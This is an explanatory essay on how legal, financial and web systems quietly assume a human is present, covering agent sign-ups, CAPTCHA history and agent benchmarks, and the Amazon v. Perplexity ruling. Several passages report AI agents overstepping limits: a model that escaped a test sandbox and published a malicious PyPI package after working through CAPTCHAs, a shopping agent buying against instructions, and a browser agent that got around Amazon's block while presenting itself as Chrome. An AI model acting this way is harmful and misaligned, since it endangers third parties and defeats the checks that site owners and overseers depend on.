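# Hidden assumptions of human presence in legal, financial and software systems

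## What does it mean for a system to assume that a person is present?

Many legal rules, financial controls and computer systems work only if a human performs the act they deal with. A contract form needs someone to agree to it, and a company can afford to offer a free trial because most customers will not bother to claim it fifty times. This condition is the assumption of human presence, and designers often leave it unstated. Simple programs have made the assumption less reliable for decades. AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as browsing, buying or filing with little or no step-by-step direction, weaken it much further because they can now complete whole transactions that used to need a person at several points.

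Opening an account with a web host is one such transaction. Cloudflare (2026), which runs hosting and security services for websites, announced on 30 April that an agent could do this for its user. Previously, a person had to visit a sign-up page, enter card details, and copy an access token (a string of characters that lets software use the account) from a dashboard into a program. Now the user logs in to the payments company Stripe and asks a coding agent to build and publish an application. The agent searches a catalogue of services and picks what it needs, such as a domain name. Stripe vouches for the user's identity. Cloudflare then opens the account, sends back the access token, and bills through a payment token, so the agent never handles the card number. The user must still accept Cloudflare's terms of service, and must add a payment method if Stripe has none on file.

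The old procedure relied on a person at every one of these points. Filling in the sign-up page was tedious, which kept the number of accounts close to the number of customers. The person at the screen could read the terms of service, whether or not they did. Typing in a card number was a sign that someone meant to pay. The checkout page also slowed spending, since a person clicking through dozens of checkouts would probably have stopped to think. This became apparent only when the page was removed. Cloudflare raises the worry that an agent might buy dozens of domains, and Stripe therefore sets a default limit of $100 a month with any one provider.

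### Agents, bots and principals

A bot is any program that acts on a service in place of a person, even a short script with no AI. A script repeats fixed steps, while an AI agent chooses its own. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) uses a textbook definition that also requires an agent to persist over time, adapt to change and pursue goals. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, the AI AGENT Act, a bill US Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, covers programs that plan, act and use tools to complete a task, rather than answering a single prompt.

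The word "agent" predates this software and has several meanings that are easy to confuse. In everyday speech, an agent is someone who handles business for others, like a travel agent. In law, an agent is someone authorised to act for another person, who can bind that person within the limits of that authority and owes them duties such as loyalty. In software, Masinter (2011), writing to the group that maintains the web's HTTP protocol, described an agent as software that does work for a person or for another agent. Reschke submitted a note to the same group specifying that "user agent", the standards term for things like browsers, could also mean a client running on its own. Usage still varies. The W3C TAG, the architecture group of the web's main standards body, counts browsers as user agents and accepts that search engines and generative AI systems can be too. The IETF's draft specification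 *HTTP Agent Profile* defines an agent as a client that sends requests without a human driving each one, which includes crawlers but excludes browsers operated by a person. US electronic-transactions law uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without review by an individual. None of the software definitions implies that the program owes anyone a duty or can bind anyone to a bargain.

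The person or company on whose behalf an agent acts is the principal. Attribution is the legal step of treating an act as the act of a particular person or company. Delegated authority is the permission a principal gives an agent, with limits on what it may do, up to what amount and until when. When people did their own shopping, there was little reason to distinguish attribution from authority, because the person who placed an order had normally decided to place it. Luitel (2026) describes how an agent's order can be traced to a user who never authorized it. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent places the order anyway. The retailer's records show an order from the user's account, the agent provider's records show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's records show the charge. All of these records may be accurate, but none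 connects the charge with the task.

Lawyers at the firm Sheppard Mullin make the same distinction in advice reported by the trade publication PYMNTS. They point out that checking that an agent belongs to a real user doesn't settle whether it may make a given purchase, at a given price and frequency. Some companies avoid the question by limiting what the agent can access. Bloomberg Government's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) reports that customers of the broker Robinhood will be able to let an agent trade from a separate account holding only the money they deposit in it. This caps the loss but doesn't prevent bad trades within the cap.

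### What the person was doing unnoticed

When the other party to a transaction was a person, designers could rely on several traits without having to specify them. Each person has only one body, so people can be counted. They act slowly, and effort is a burden to them. They can understand what is in front of them, and they usually mean what they do. A court can find them afterwards.

Counting may be the hardest of these jobs to replace. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a user who lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out a cluster of cheap agents that later cease to exist. Months later, investigators arrive to ask about unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network. With no bodies to count, it is unclear whether the original assistant and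 its copies are eighteen actors or one, and whether the cheap agents count separately or as parts of something larger.

A simulation in *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) suggests that the technical facts will not settle the question either. It had 16 providers of route planning, 16 exact copies of their planning software, and 8 customers with 64 tasks. Under one set of rules, each copy became a new supplier with its own account, and the run ended with 40 economic participants. Under another, the copies were extra capacity that the original providers licensed out, and the run ended with 24 participants plus 64 short-lived executors that never held an account. A third set made each copy a successor that shared its source's obligations, which again gave 40 participants but with different duties. The software did exactly the same things at the same times in all three runs,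 so the number of participants and who owed what to whom depended on the rules alone. The simulation was small, and every task in it succeeded. It shows that all three sets of rules are coherent enough to run, but not which would work best.

Institutions had to work to make humans identifiable too. Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in *An Economy of AI Agents* that the Qin dynasty imposed surnames so that it could tax and conscript people, and that access to courts today depends on registered births and official identity numbers. But those registers had a convenient unit to record, because one human cannot temporarily become several.

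Slowness and effort kept volumes down without anyone passing a rule. Economists have long asked why one big firm does not produce everything, and many of their answers are about people, who cannot put all they know into words, shirk, and are expensive to supervise. Hadfield and Koh argue that these obstacles seem intrinsic to humans and not to AI, since software passes on information almost instantly and its designers can try to leave out the dislike of work. Their argument concerns the size of firms, but it also applies to anything that effort used to limit. Gurney points out, however, that copying an agent moves scarcity to computing power, access and verification rather than abolishing it. An agent's thousandth request still requires something of its principal, though generally a lot less than a thousandth letter requires of the person writing it.

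Consumer law gives buyers information on the assumption that a human will receive it and exercise judgment. The Regulatory Review describes this assumption as failing when an AI agent buys without meaningful human review. Artzt, a lawyer, and deVadoss, an AI researcher, observe in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that an organisation could always explain why something had happened by pointing to a person's intention, because someone had decided to approve it or act on it. In a chain of agents, each step may look minor, and one agent can take another's mistake as fact.

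Arbel and colleagues argue that sanctions deter only if they fall on whoever did wrong and set back something the wrongdoer is pursuing. They distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity ties an AI's act to a human principal, much as know-your-customer checks require a bank to establish who is behind an account. "Thick" identity identifies the AI itself as a lasting entity with coherent goals, so that a penalty can affect its behaviour directly. Thin identity is enough where the human could have prevented the harm, but Arbel and colleagues think humans will often lack that control as agents run for longer with less supervision. Hadfield and Koh note a practical difficulty with penalising the agent itself: it would need assets in its own name that a court could seize.

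### How the assumption gets in

Some laws explicitly require a person. Delaware, as Arbel and colleagues mention, requires corporate directors to be natural persons, the legal term for human beings. US copyright law comes close to doing the same. The Copyright Act does not define "author", so when Stephen Thaler applied to register an image with his "Creativity Machine" as its sole author, judges had to decide whether an author must be human. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit held that an author must be. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* lists the provisions behind the decision: copyright lasts for a term tied to a human lifespan, passes to widows and children, and is transferred by a signed document. A machine has no lifespan, heirs or signature. Judge Millett wrote that the Act "makes no sense if an 'author' is not a human being", as Bloomberg Government's *Denial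 of Copyright to AI ‘Author’ Affirmed by D.C. Circuit* reports. She relied on the provisions taken together. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Copyright For AI-Created Artwork* reports that she denied any one of them was a necessary condition, since many authors have no children.

More often the designers settled for a proxy, something easy to observe that normally meant a person was present. A click on "I agree" is a proxy for consent. Opening a bank account in person was another proxy, which the Miami Herald describes as the financial system's way of making sure that a person stood behind the money. In April 2026 the San Francisco company Meow began letting AI agents open accounts. Crawford (2026) announced in *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* that a customer's agent could open a business checking account, issue cards and send payments. The Miami Herald adds that the agent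 can form the company first, all from a single typed instruction. A completed application is therefore much weaker evidence than it was that a person filled it in. Banks still have a duty to know their customers, but they need something other than the form to meet it.

The last way a system can assume that a person is present is the hardest to notice, because the assumption isn't written down. A complaints office hires enough staff for the number of people it expects to complain. No regulation or software control limits that number. It is limited by people's patience, and managers may not discover that they depended on this until the volume changes. People's hesitation before buying a twelfth domain was a similar unwritten limit until Stripe put a number on it.

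### Four outcomes

When an agent takes the person's place, a mechanism that relied on the person can end up in one or more of four conditions.

- It holds: it still does its job, either because the job never depended on a person or because a person is still there where it counts.
- It fails: it goes on running but no longer achieves its purpose, even if everyone involved is honest.
- It becomes exploitable: somebody can profit from the gap. The Regulatory Review gives the case of a developer who sets up a shopping agent to favour retailers that share their revenue, through settings the user never sees.
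- It shuts out legitimate agents: it turns away software that has a real principal and real permission.

The authorship rule in *Thaler* holds. Thaler named a machine as the only author and the Copyright Office refused to register the work, but people who use AI in their own work can still register it. The case was unusually simple, though, because Thaler argued only about a work with no human author.

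If an agent clicks "I agree" and the user never sees the terms, the click is not evidence that anyone considered them, even if a court later decides that it is binding. Sheppard Mullin's lawyers suggest that merchants might add a CAPTCHA, an automated test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Where the test works, it will also stop agents whose users did send them to buy something. That tradeoff may make sense for a mortgage but not for a shirt.

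### Whether old rules can absorb new actors

Hadfield and Koh argue that the institutions behind markets "were built by and for human agents". Contract, property and agency law presuppose parties whom others can identify and hold to account, and AI agents so far lack the registers that make this possible. Gurney reaches a similar view by analysing a service contract, which combines a lasting identity, a skill, a duty to perform, liability and a claim to payment. The combination makes sense when one person holds all five, but engineers can assign each to a different place. Kolt expects AI agents to use the law as well as be subject to it, by signing contracts and perhaps bringing lawsuits, and doubts that rules made without such actors in mind will fit them easily. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, leave open whether laws made for humans and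 their organisations can usefully apply to AI systems.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes furthest, arguing that modern law cannot deal with the autonomy of AI and that applying it would be like reading a criminal statute to a horse. But courts have dealt with horses for centuries by holding their owners responsible. Holding users responsible for their AI agents is harder because, as Hadfield and Koh point out, few legal regimes make people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor control, and users are giving agents ever broader instructions.

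Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues, on the other side, that general law needs little change and that lawmakers do damage when they write rules for a particular technology. One of his examples is the elevator. Elisha Otis demonstrated his safety brake in 1854 by having an assistant cut the rope while he stood on the platform, but the public stayed nervous for years. Courts mostly handled elevator accidents by applying the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. Legislatures, meanwhile, wrote rules such as Minnesota's requirement for licensed operators, which applied only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Dickinson thinks such laws go out of date quickly and that established companies tend to shape them to their own advantage.

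Dickinson makes the same point about defamation by chatbots. A publisher is liable if, through some fault of its own, it spreads a false and damaging statement, and the law has never required that a human compose the words. A Georgia court, for example, allowed a libel claim over a misprinted slogan in a telephone directory. Dickinson concedes that new technology often requires some legal innovation, and that the usual ways of finding fault work poorly when an opaque system causes harm and no mistake can be identified. But he argues that common law already has several remedies for that situation, including strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven, whose work The Regulatory Review summarises, likewise rejects "technological exceptionalism" and proposes targeted refinements to tort law.

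On liability this is a strong position, and people who want new institutions have to explain why courts could not reach the same results case by case. But Dickinson's examples all begin with an injured person and a defendant before a judge, and a sign-up page involves neither. If a complaints office relied on people's limited patience to keep the number of complaints down, a doctrine of reasonable care will not restore that limit, and someone has to choose a new one. The corporation is probably the best precedent for a new kind of actor, and it partly supports both sides. General rules of contract and property now apply to corporations, but legislatures first had to create a registration system so that others could identify a firm and sue it, and Delaware still requires a corporation's directors to be human.

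## Can a website still tell a person from a program?

No one checks in person who is filling in a sign-up page, so for more than twenty years websites have relied on the CAPTCHA to keep programs out. It is usually a small puzzle, such as copying a line of distorted letters or clicking every photograph in a grid that shows a bus. Solving it counts as evidence that the visitor is a person and lets them continue to the account form or the checkout. That evidence is strong only if people do much better at the puzzle than programs do.

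### The original bet

The need for such a test was clear by November 1999, when the technology site Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Slashdot recorded voters' internet addresses to stop people voting twice. But as von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003) recount in *CAPTCHA*, students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own. MIT won narrowly, by 21,156 votes to Carnegie Mellon's 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000.

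Von Ahn and colleagues define a CAPTCHA as a program that can generate and grade tests which most humans pass and current programs fail. More precisely, most people must pass with a probability above some level β, and any program that passes with a probability above a lower level η must amount to a solution of a hard problem in artificial intelligence. A problem counts as hard simply if researchers in the field agree that it is. They add that nobody can prove a program could never pass, because on a mechanistic view the human brain is itself a program that passes.

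They saw a benefit in this either way. If the problem stayed unsolved, websites could tell people from programs, and if somebody solved it, AI would have gained a useful ability such as reading distorted text. Many AI researchers already expected every such problem to be solved eventually. That would have been alarming in encryption, where a message may have to stay secret for years. But a CAPTCHA only has to resist programs for the short time a visitor has to answer, and once programs learned to solve one puzzle, sites could switch to another.

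A site could also widen a small gap by repeating the test. If the best program passes one time in ten, its chance of passing twice in a row is one in a hundred. The number of rounds needed grows with 1/(β − η)², where β − η is the gap between the pass rates of people and programs, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the rounds. The method requires people to pass more often than programs and to put up with the extra rounds.

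The bet also had an economic side. As Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) explain in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, free email and similar services rest on an unstated bargain in which each user is an individual who looks at advertisements in exchange for the service. A spammer who opens thousands of mailboxes breaks that bargain. A puzzle takes an ordinary user a few seconds, once, but it was supposed to require so much programming from a spammer that opening accounts in bulk would be unprofitable.

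### Paying people to pass

Software struggled at first. Motoyama and colleagues tested a program written to read puzzles from the popular service reCAPTCHA. It solved 30% of those from early 2008 and 18% of those from late 2009, while people solved 75–90%. reCAPTCHA then changed its puzzles again. The website had the advantage that attackers usually have in computer security, because it could produce something new that the other side had to recognise. Motoyama and colleagues calculated that a $10,000 solver with 30% accuracy would have to run more than 65 million times before it became cheaper than hired labour. The owner of one solving service told them he had tried software and found it "a big waste of time".

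Hired labour undermined CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. In 2006 an advertisement for a full-time solver drew bids of about $10 per thousand puzzles. By 2010 services sold solutions for as little as $1 per thousand, and the labour cost about half that. Krebs on Security (2010), a site that reports on online crime, described a service that charged the same price, only for correct answers, and claimed a success rate of at least 80%. Its workers, in China, India and Eastern Europe, earned pennies an hour. Solvers were also versatile. Anderson (2010), writing about the work of Motoyama and colleagues, mentions two correct solutions to CAPTCHAs in Klingon, the invented language from *Star Trek*.

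In a narrow sense the test gave the right result every time, because a human did read the letters and type them in. But that person had no connection with the account and no interest in what happened to it. The website had tested for a person because one person normally wants one mailbox. Once solutions were for sale, a person at the keyboard no longer implied someone who wanted a single mailbox. At $1 per thousand solutions, a CAPTCHA deters hardly anyone except those who stand to make less than a tenth of a cent from getting through. Motoyama and colleagues concluded, in a passage that Anderson quotes, that a CAPTCHA is better regarded as an economic obstacle than a technological one. Krebs on Security (2012) judged that it would remain an ineffective defence against automated account creation for as long as people would do this work for pennies a day.

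### From letters to behaviour

By 2014, automated tools could read distorted text with more than 99% accuracy, according to research cited in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023). Websites have turned to photographs, sliding puzzle pieces and small games, and increasingly to scoring how a visitor behaves. Searles and colleagues checked 200 of the most popular websites by hand and found distorted text on only 14. They found reCAPTCHA, which Google now owns, on 68.

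reCAPTCHA often shows visitors only a box to tick. Google's software analyses the visitor's behaviour and either accepts the click or follows it with a set of images. In an experiment by Searles and colleagues, 85% of participants on the easiest setting and 71% on the strictest only had to tick the box. Providers of slider puzzles also check the timing and accuracy of the drag for signs of a bot.

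A CAPTCHA puzzle was supposed to be something a program could not do, whereas a behavioural score relies on things that programs tend to do differently from people. Von Ahn and colleagues wanted a CAPTCHA's code to be public, with only the random numbers behind each puzzle kept secret, so that nobody could beat the test without advancing AI. Behavioural scoring loses that guarantee because it works best when outsiders don't know what counts as human. Google does not tell websites which visitors had to solve image puzzles, so a shop may be unable to explain to a customer why the page was so difficult.

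In the same experiment, Searles and colleagues had 1,400 paid participants solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds then in use. Ticking the reCAPTCHA box took a median of 3.7 seconds. reCAPTCHA's image puzzles took 15 to 26 seconds on average, and people got about 81% of them right. On hCaptcha, a rival image service, people took 18 to 32 seconds and got 71% to 81% right, depending on the setting.

Searles and colleagues compared these numbers with published results for programs, which included 85% accuracy on reCAPTCHA's images and 98% on hCaptcha's, the latter in about 15 seconds. The comparison supports the conclusion that purpose-built software had reached roughly human accuracy on several common types of CAPTCHA by 2023. It doesn't show that programs had overtaken people, because the program figures came from earlier papers and the two groups never faced the same puzzles under the same conditions.

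### When the program is an AI agent

A purpose-built solver handles one kind of puzzle, so changing the puzzle used to be an effective defense. An AI agent encounters a CAPTCHA while doing another task and has to deal with whatever kind it finds. If it can solve a puzzle it wasn't prepared for, the website loses most of the advantage that Motoyama and colleagues described.

In May 2025, AI agents failed most CAPTCHA puzzles that people could solve. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in a web browser on 225 puzzles of 20 kinds, leaving out distorted text and simple image classification because basic programs could already solve those. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40%, and no other agent got above 25%. Each agent attempted each kind of puzzle only once, so one lucky guess could change its score noticeably,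 but not by nearly enough to match people. The paper lists a cost of $66.40 for o3. Even if that covered all 225 puzzles, it comes to about 30 cents each, roughly 300 times what a human solver charged in 2010.

Results were quite different a year later. Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight agents in *HLL* ("Humanity's Last Line of Verification"), released in June 2026. *HLL* covers ten families of CAPTCHA, from copying text to aligning sliders and restoring scrambled tiles. The table gives success rates in percent for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The two page columns cover all ten families, the harder-puzzles column covers five, and the process-check column covers eight.

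| Model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Process checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 62.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8 | 65.8 | 24.0 | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 37.0 | 26.3 |
| Grok 4 | 58.2 | 48.8 | 9.0 | 11.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4 | 26.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

Scores varied widely around the averages. Four of the models copied text without error, but all of them had difficulty clicking a set of icons in the right order. Opus 4.6 did best on the icons with 55.5%, and GPT-5.4 managed 25%. Sonnet 4.6 had a perfect score on text and zero on scrambled tiles. Whether a website could keep out an agent therefore depended heavily on which puzzle the site used and which model the agent ran on.

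Irrelevant or deceptive content around the puzzle lowered most scores. GPT-5.4's average held steady only because large changes cancelled out. Its score rose from 68.5% to 100% on sliders and fell from 61.5% to 26% on a puzzle that involves rearranging a board.

Checking the process made far more difference. In this setting, Song and colleagues accepted a correct answer only if the recorded clicks and drags were consistent with someone working the puzzle. On the same eight families, Opus 4.6 fell from 88.0% to 23.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 71.3% to 45.0%. Opus 4.6 had restored 96.5% of the scrambled tiles on a clean page, but it passed none with the process checked. The agents often reached the right answer in a way that the rules rejected, which is good evidence for behavioural scoring. However, the checks are much simpler than those in a commercial bot-detection system, and the main results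 compare agents with one another, so they do not establish how many people would fail the same rules.

The clean-page scores also undo the argument that repeating the test can separate people from programs. Suppose people pass 93.3% of the time, as in Open CaptchaWorld, and the best program passes 40%. Requiring three passes in a row then admits 81% of people and 6% of programs. If the program passes 90% of the time, as Opus 4.6 did, the same requirement admits 73% of programs and still refuses one person in five. By the 1/(β − η)² rule, the site would need about 260 times as many rounds to separate the two groups equally well. The two sets of puzzles differ, so this is only an illustration, but no plausible correction would reduce the number of rounds to one a customer would tolerate.

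### A stuck model and a finished game

Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since, and in September 2026 two reports about such models appeared to contradict each other.

In one security exercise, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 reached the open internet because of a configuration mistake. The model, which kept describing its surroundings as a simulation, tried to register an account with PyPI, the public repository for Python software, so that it could upload a malicious package. Anthropic published the transcript, which *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reports is 1,022 pages long. A remarkable amount of it is about CAPTCHAs. *AI Models Can Crack Everything But CAPTCHAs* (Dellinger, 2026) describes the model trying to pick the shape that did not match the others. The model went over the same images repeatedly until the challenge expired and it had to start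 again. It also spent half an hour on further CAPTCHAs after creating the email address it wanted.

Colin Fraser, a data scientist who read the transcript, said CAPTCHAs took up "like 95%" of it. That is probably an impression rather than a count, because Anthropic's timeline also includes long stretches when the model was trying email providers and looking for a phone number. The CAPTCHAs took up a lot of the model's time, but the session was going to last many hours anyway, and the model eventually registered an account and published its package. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and PyPI removed it within an hour.

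The other report pointed the opposite way. In the same week Lausson (2026) reported in *« I'm Not a Robot »* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had finished all 48 levels of a browser game of that name, a series of CAPTCHAs designed to be infuriating. The security writer Bruce Schneier set the two stories side by side. "It's hard to know what to believe right now," Schneier (2026) wrote in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*

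The two reports conflict less than they seem to. They involve different models, and the Mythos 5 run was older than its publication date suggests, since Anthropic had stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July. The tasks also differed. Mythos 5 faced live services, which have more reason than a game to look for suspicious behaviour and let a challenge expire because they have accounts to protect. Both reports fit HLL's earlier finding that a model can be good at finding answers but bad at giving them in an acceptable way.

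Even so, Astra's run is a problem for any website that relies on a puzzle alone. The game has 48 different challenges, and in some the player must first work out the rules, so a new puzzle is unlikely to stop a model that can finish the game. Some people cannot finish it. One reader who commented on Schneier's post could not get past the fourth level, where the player has to pick out vegetables, and another had to look up help for tic-tac-toe. A test that a program passes and a person fails is the reverse of the one von Ahn and colleagues defined.

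### Refusing the wrong visitor

A website that tests its visitors may let in a program it meant to keep out or turn away a person it should have served. A stricter test makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. When programs were much worse than people at these tests, a site could use one that nearly everyone could pass and still stop most bots. As that gap narrows, the site turns away more people for each additional bot it stops.

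There are already many such people. In a further experiment by Searles and colleagues on how many participants would give up, 174 of the 574 who started (30%) did. Participants who met the CAPTCHAs while filling in account forms were more than twice as likely to leave as those who had agreed just to solve CAPTCHAs. Filling in ten forms in a row is tedious, so 30% is not an estimate of the customers a shop would lose to one puzzle. On the other hand, these participants were being paid to stay, and doubling the pay halved the dropout rate among those filling in forms.

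The burden is also uneven, with older participants slower on almost every type. On the difficult hCaptcha setting, the trend fitted by Searles and colleagues adds about 0.28 seconds per year of age, so a 70-year-old would need about 11 seconds more than a 30-year-old. Von Ahn and colleagues warned in 2003 that success might depend on a person's native language or on sensory disabilities, and that colour-blind people might do badly on a test that involved telling colours apart. Their definition only requires that most people pass, so a test that 95% of people can solve meets it even if the same 5% fail every time, as people who cannot see the pictures would.

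Behavioural scoring spares many visitors the picture tests, but it may create a similar problem. People who operate a computer by keyboard or voice do not move a mouse the way most people do. If the software treats unusual movement as a sign of automation, it will refuse some disabled visitors even when their answers are correct. These visitors also have particularly good reasons to let an AI agent click for them.

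Software agents doing legitimate tasks are the newest group at risk of being refused, because a CAPTCHA can't tell them from abusive programs and, when it works, blocks both. This hardly mattered in 2003, when a program filling in a sign-up form was very likely abusive and a site could treat all programs as abusers.

This gives developers of legitimate agents a reason to make them good at passing the test. Luo and colleagues argue that because CAPTCHAs block agents from shops and login pages, solving them "must become a core capability" if agents are to be useful. But spammers can use the same capability, so the test protects people less as honest developers improve it. The incentive would weaken if an honest agent could get in without posing as a human, for instance by signing its requests, or if people could prove they are human with a credential instead of a puzzle. Neither would oblige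 a website to admit agents or settle whether it may lawfully refuse one that has its user's permission.

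## Who is acting when an agent uses someone's account?

A CAPTCHA usually guards the sign-up page. Once a customer has logged in, the website relies on a simpler tool, the cookie. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital-rights group, described how this works in a brief to a US appeals court. When a user logs in to Amazon, Amazon's server creates a cookie, a string of characters tied to that user, and sends it to the browser. The browser stores the cookie and sends it back on later visits, so the user doesn't have to type the password again. Most major browsers work this way.

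A shop's server can check that a login cookie is valid, but not who or what sent it, so in effect it treats any sender as the account holder. That was reasonable when the only people likely to have a customer's cookie were the customer, perhaps someone else in the household, and occasionally a thief. An AI agent working in a logged-in browser is none of these. The customer has invited it, but the shop may have forbidden it, and its requests carry the same cookie as the customer's own.

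Liability under computer-crime law depends on whether a person had permission to access a computer. The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), whose first version Congress passed in 1984 to deal with hacking. To sue under the relevant provision, a company must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded its authorisation, and thereby obtained information, and that this caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year (Judge Smith, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, 2026). Violating the same provision is also a crime, so a ruling in a dispute between two companies can determine who may face prosecution.

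Smith was deciding *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the first case in which a federal appeals court applied this law to an AI agent, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

### How Comet shops

Perplexity, an AI startup, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. It runs on the user's computer and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. If a user asks for something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. The user's browser then sends the requests to Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. If the user is logged in, the Assistant can complete the purchase through the user's account. Perplexity said in a post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025) that the login details stay on the user's device.

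Kaba (2025), writing as Amazon's lawyer in the letter *Demand to Cease and Desist*, says that in November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies agreed on terms. Perplexity was plainly the account holder in that earlier arrangement. With Comet, the account belonged to the customer, so it was much harder to say who was using it.

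Amazon's main complaint was that the Assistant did not identify itself. Browsers send websites a short label, the user-agent string, identifying the software making the request. Kaba accused Perplexity of passing Comet off as Google Chrome. He also wrote that when Amazon blocked the Assistant in August 2025, Perplexity took less than 24 hours to release a version that got past the block. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the label. A label identifying the Assistant would have let Amazon block it, so Perplexity had a commercial reason not to use one. Perplexity publicly answered that Amazon wanted to stop people using their own assistants because it cared more about showing them advertisements.

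Amazon sued in November 2025. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the Assistant out of the store while the case continued. She had indicated at the hearing that the question was close, but she found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect. Riley's *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that one judge at the June appeal hearing worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the order. On 4 August the three judges threw out the injunction.

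### The user accesses, the Assistant helps

The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. Smith, writing for the panel, began with the word "whoever". Federal criminal law elsewhere defines it to include individuals, corporations and other associations, and a dictionary defines it as "the person who". Smith reasoned that the Assistant is a tool, "however advanced", and therefore cannot access anything in the statute's sense.

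This did not clear Perplexity, because a corporation counts as a person and can break into a computer by using a tool. The panel therefore had to decide whether Perplexity had used the Assistant to access Amazon's servers. It followed *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court read "access" to mean entering a computer system or a part of one, such as a folder or database. Perplexity received pictures of the user's screen and sent back instructions. The panel held that neither activity by itself amounted to entering Amazon's servers, which the user had entered with the Assistant's help.

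The panel found no access by Perplexity that required authorisation, so it did not decide whether Perplexity was authorised. Amazon's repeated warnings and the missing label, which were central to its complaint, therefore did not affect the result.

Smith supported this reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute against liability. If Perplexity was breaking into Amazon, the customers who asked it to shop there might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding the offence. Smith doubted that Congress would have exposed them to criminal liability.

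Amazon had also sued under a similar California statute, and the panel rejected that claim for the same reason. This part of the ruling is less convincing, because the California law also covers a person who "causes" a computer to be accessed, and Perplexity's instructions to the browser come fairly close to doing that in the ordinary sense of the word. Smith accepted that the state definition might be broader but said the user was still the person accessing Amazon.

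### Power Ventures and Van Buren

Amazon relied heavily on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. In a promotion that rewarded users for inviting others, it caused messages to go to their friends through Facebook. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop, but Power carried on. The court compared the users' consent to letting a friend use their computer, and accepted that Power could at first have taken it as permission. But it held Power liable for continuing after the letter. Kaba quoted the court's warning that once a site has revoked permission, "technological gamesmanship" is no excuse.

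Power's case closely resembles Comet's, since in both cases users invited a company in, the site objected and the company continued. Smith answered that the earlier court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had focused on whether that access was authorised. Perplexity disputed that it had accessed the site's computers.

Perplexity preferred the precedent in which Meta sued BrandTotal over a browser extension. The extension passively recorded what Facebook had already sent to users' computers, and a district court declined to treat that as access to Facebook's computers. Smith found this comparison imperfect as well, because the Assistant does more than collect data. Comet's case falls between the two precedents, and the panel considered it closer to BrandTotal's, largely because of the route the data took.

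In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) welcomes the decision but notes that it distinguishes *Power Ventures* without overturning it. A company that enters a website itself, after the owner has told it to stop, still cannot rely on its users' consent.

*Van Buren* also affects what an agent may do inside an account. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, people exceed their authorised access when they take information from parts of a computer that are off-limits to them, but not when they use permitted information for an improper purpose. An agent in a customer's account mostly opens pages the customer is entitled to open. After *Van Buren*, it is probably hard to argue that an order history becomes off-limits to its owner because software fetched it.

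### Who should decide which software gets in

Amazon's strongest argument was that the user gives a single instruction and Perplexity's servers then make the decisions about how to navigate the store. Amazon pointed to Perplexity's own description of the Assistant as behaving "like an efficient human shopper". Perplexity compared the Assistant with Apple's browser Safari, which can fill in a customer's address at checkout, but Safari does not look for the product. In Amazon's view, the user's computer only relays Perplexity's commands to the store, and relaying a command shouldn't change who gave it.

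This description of what happens seems accurate, and the panel did not deny that Perplexity helps steer the agent. The panel's answer depended on the narrow meaning of "access" and on its reluctance to read a criminal law broadly.

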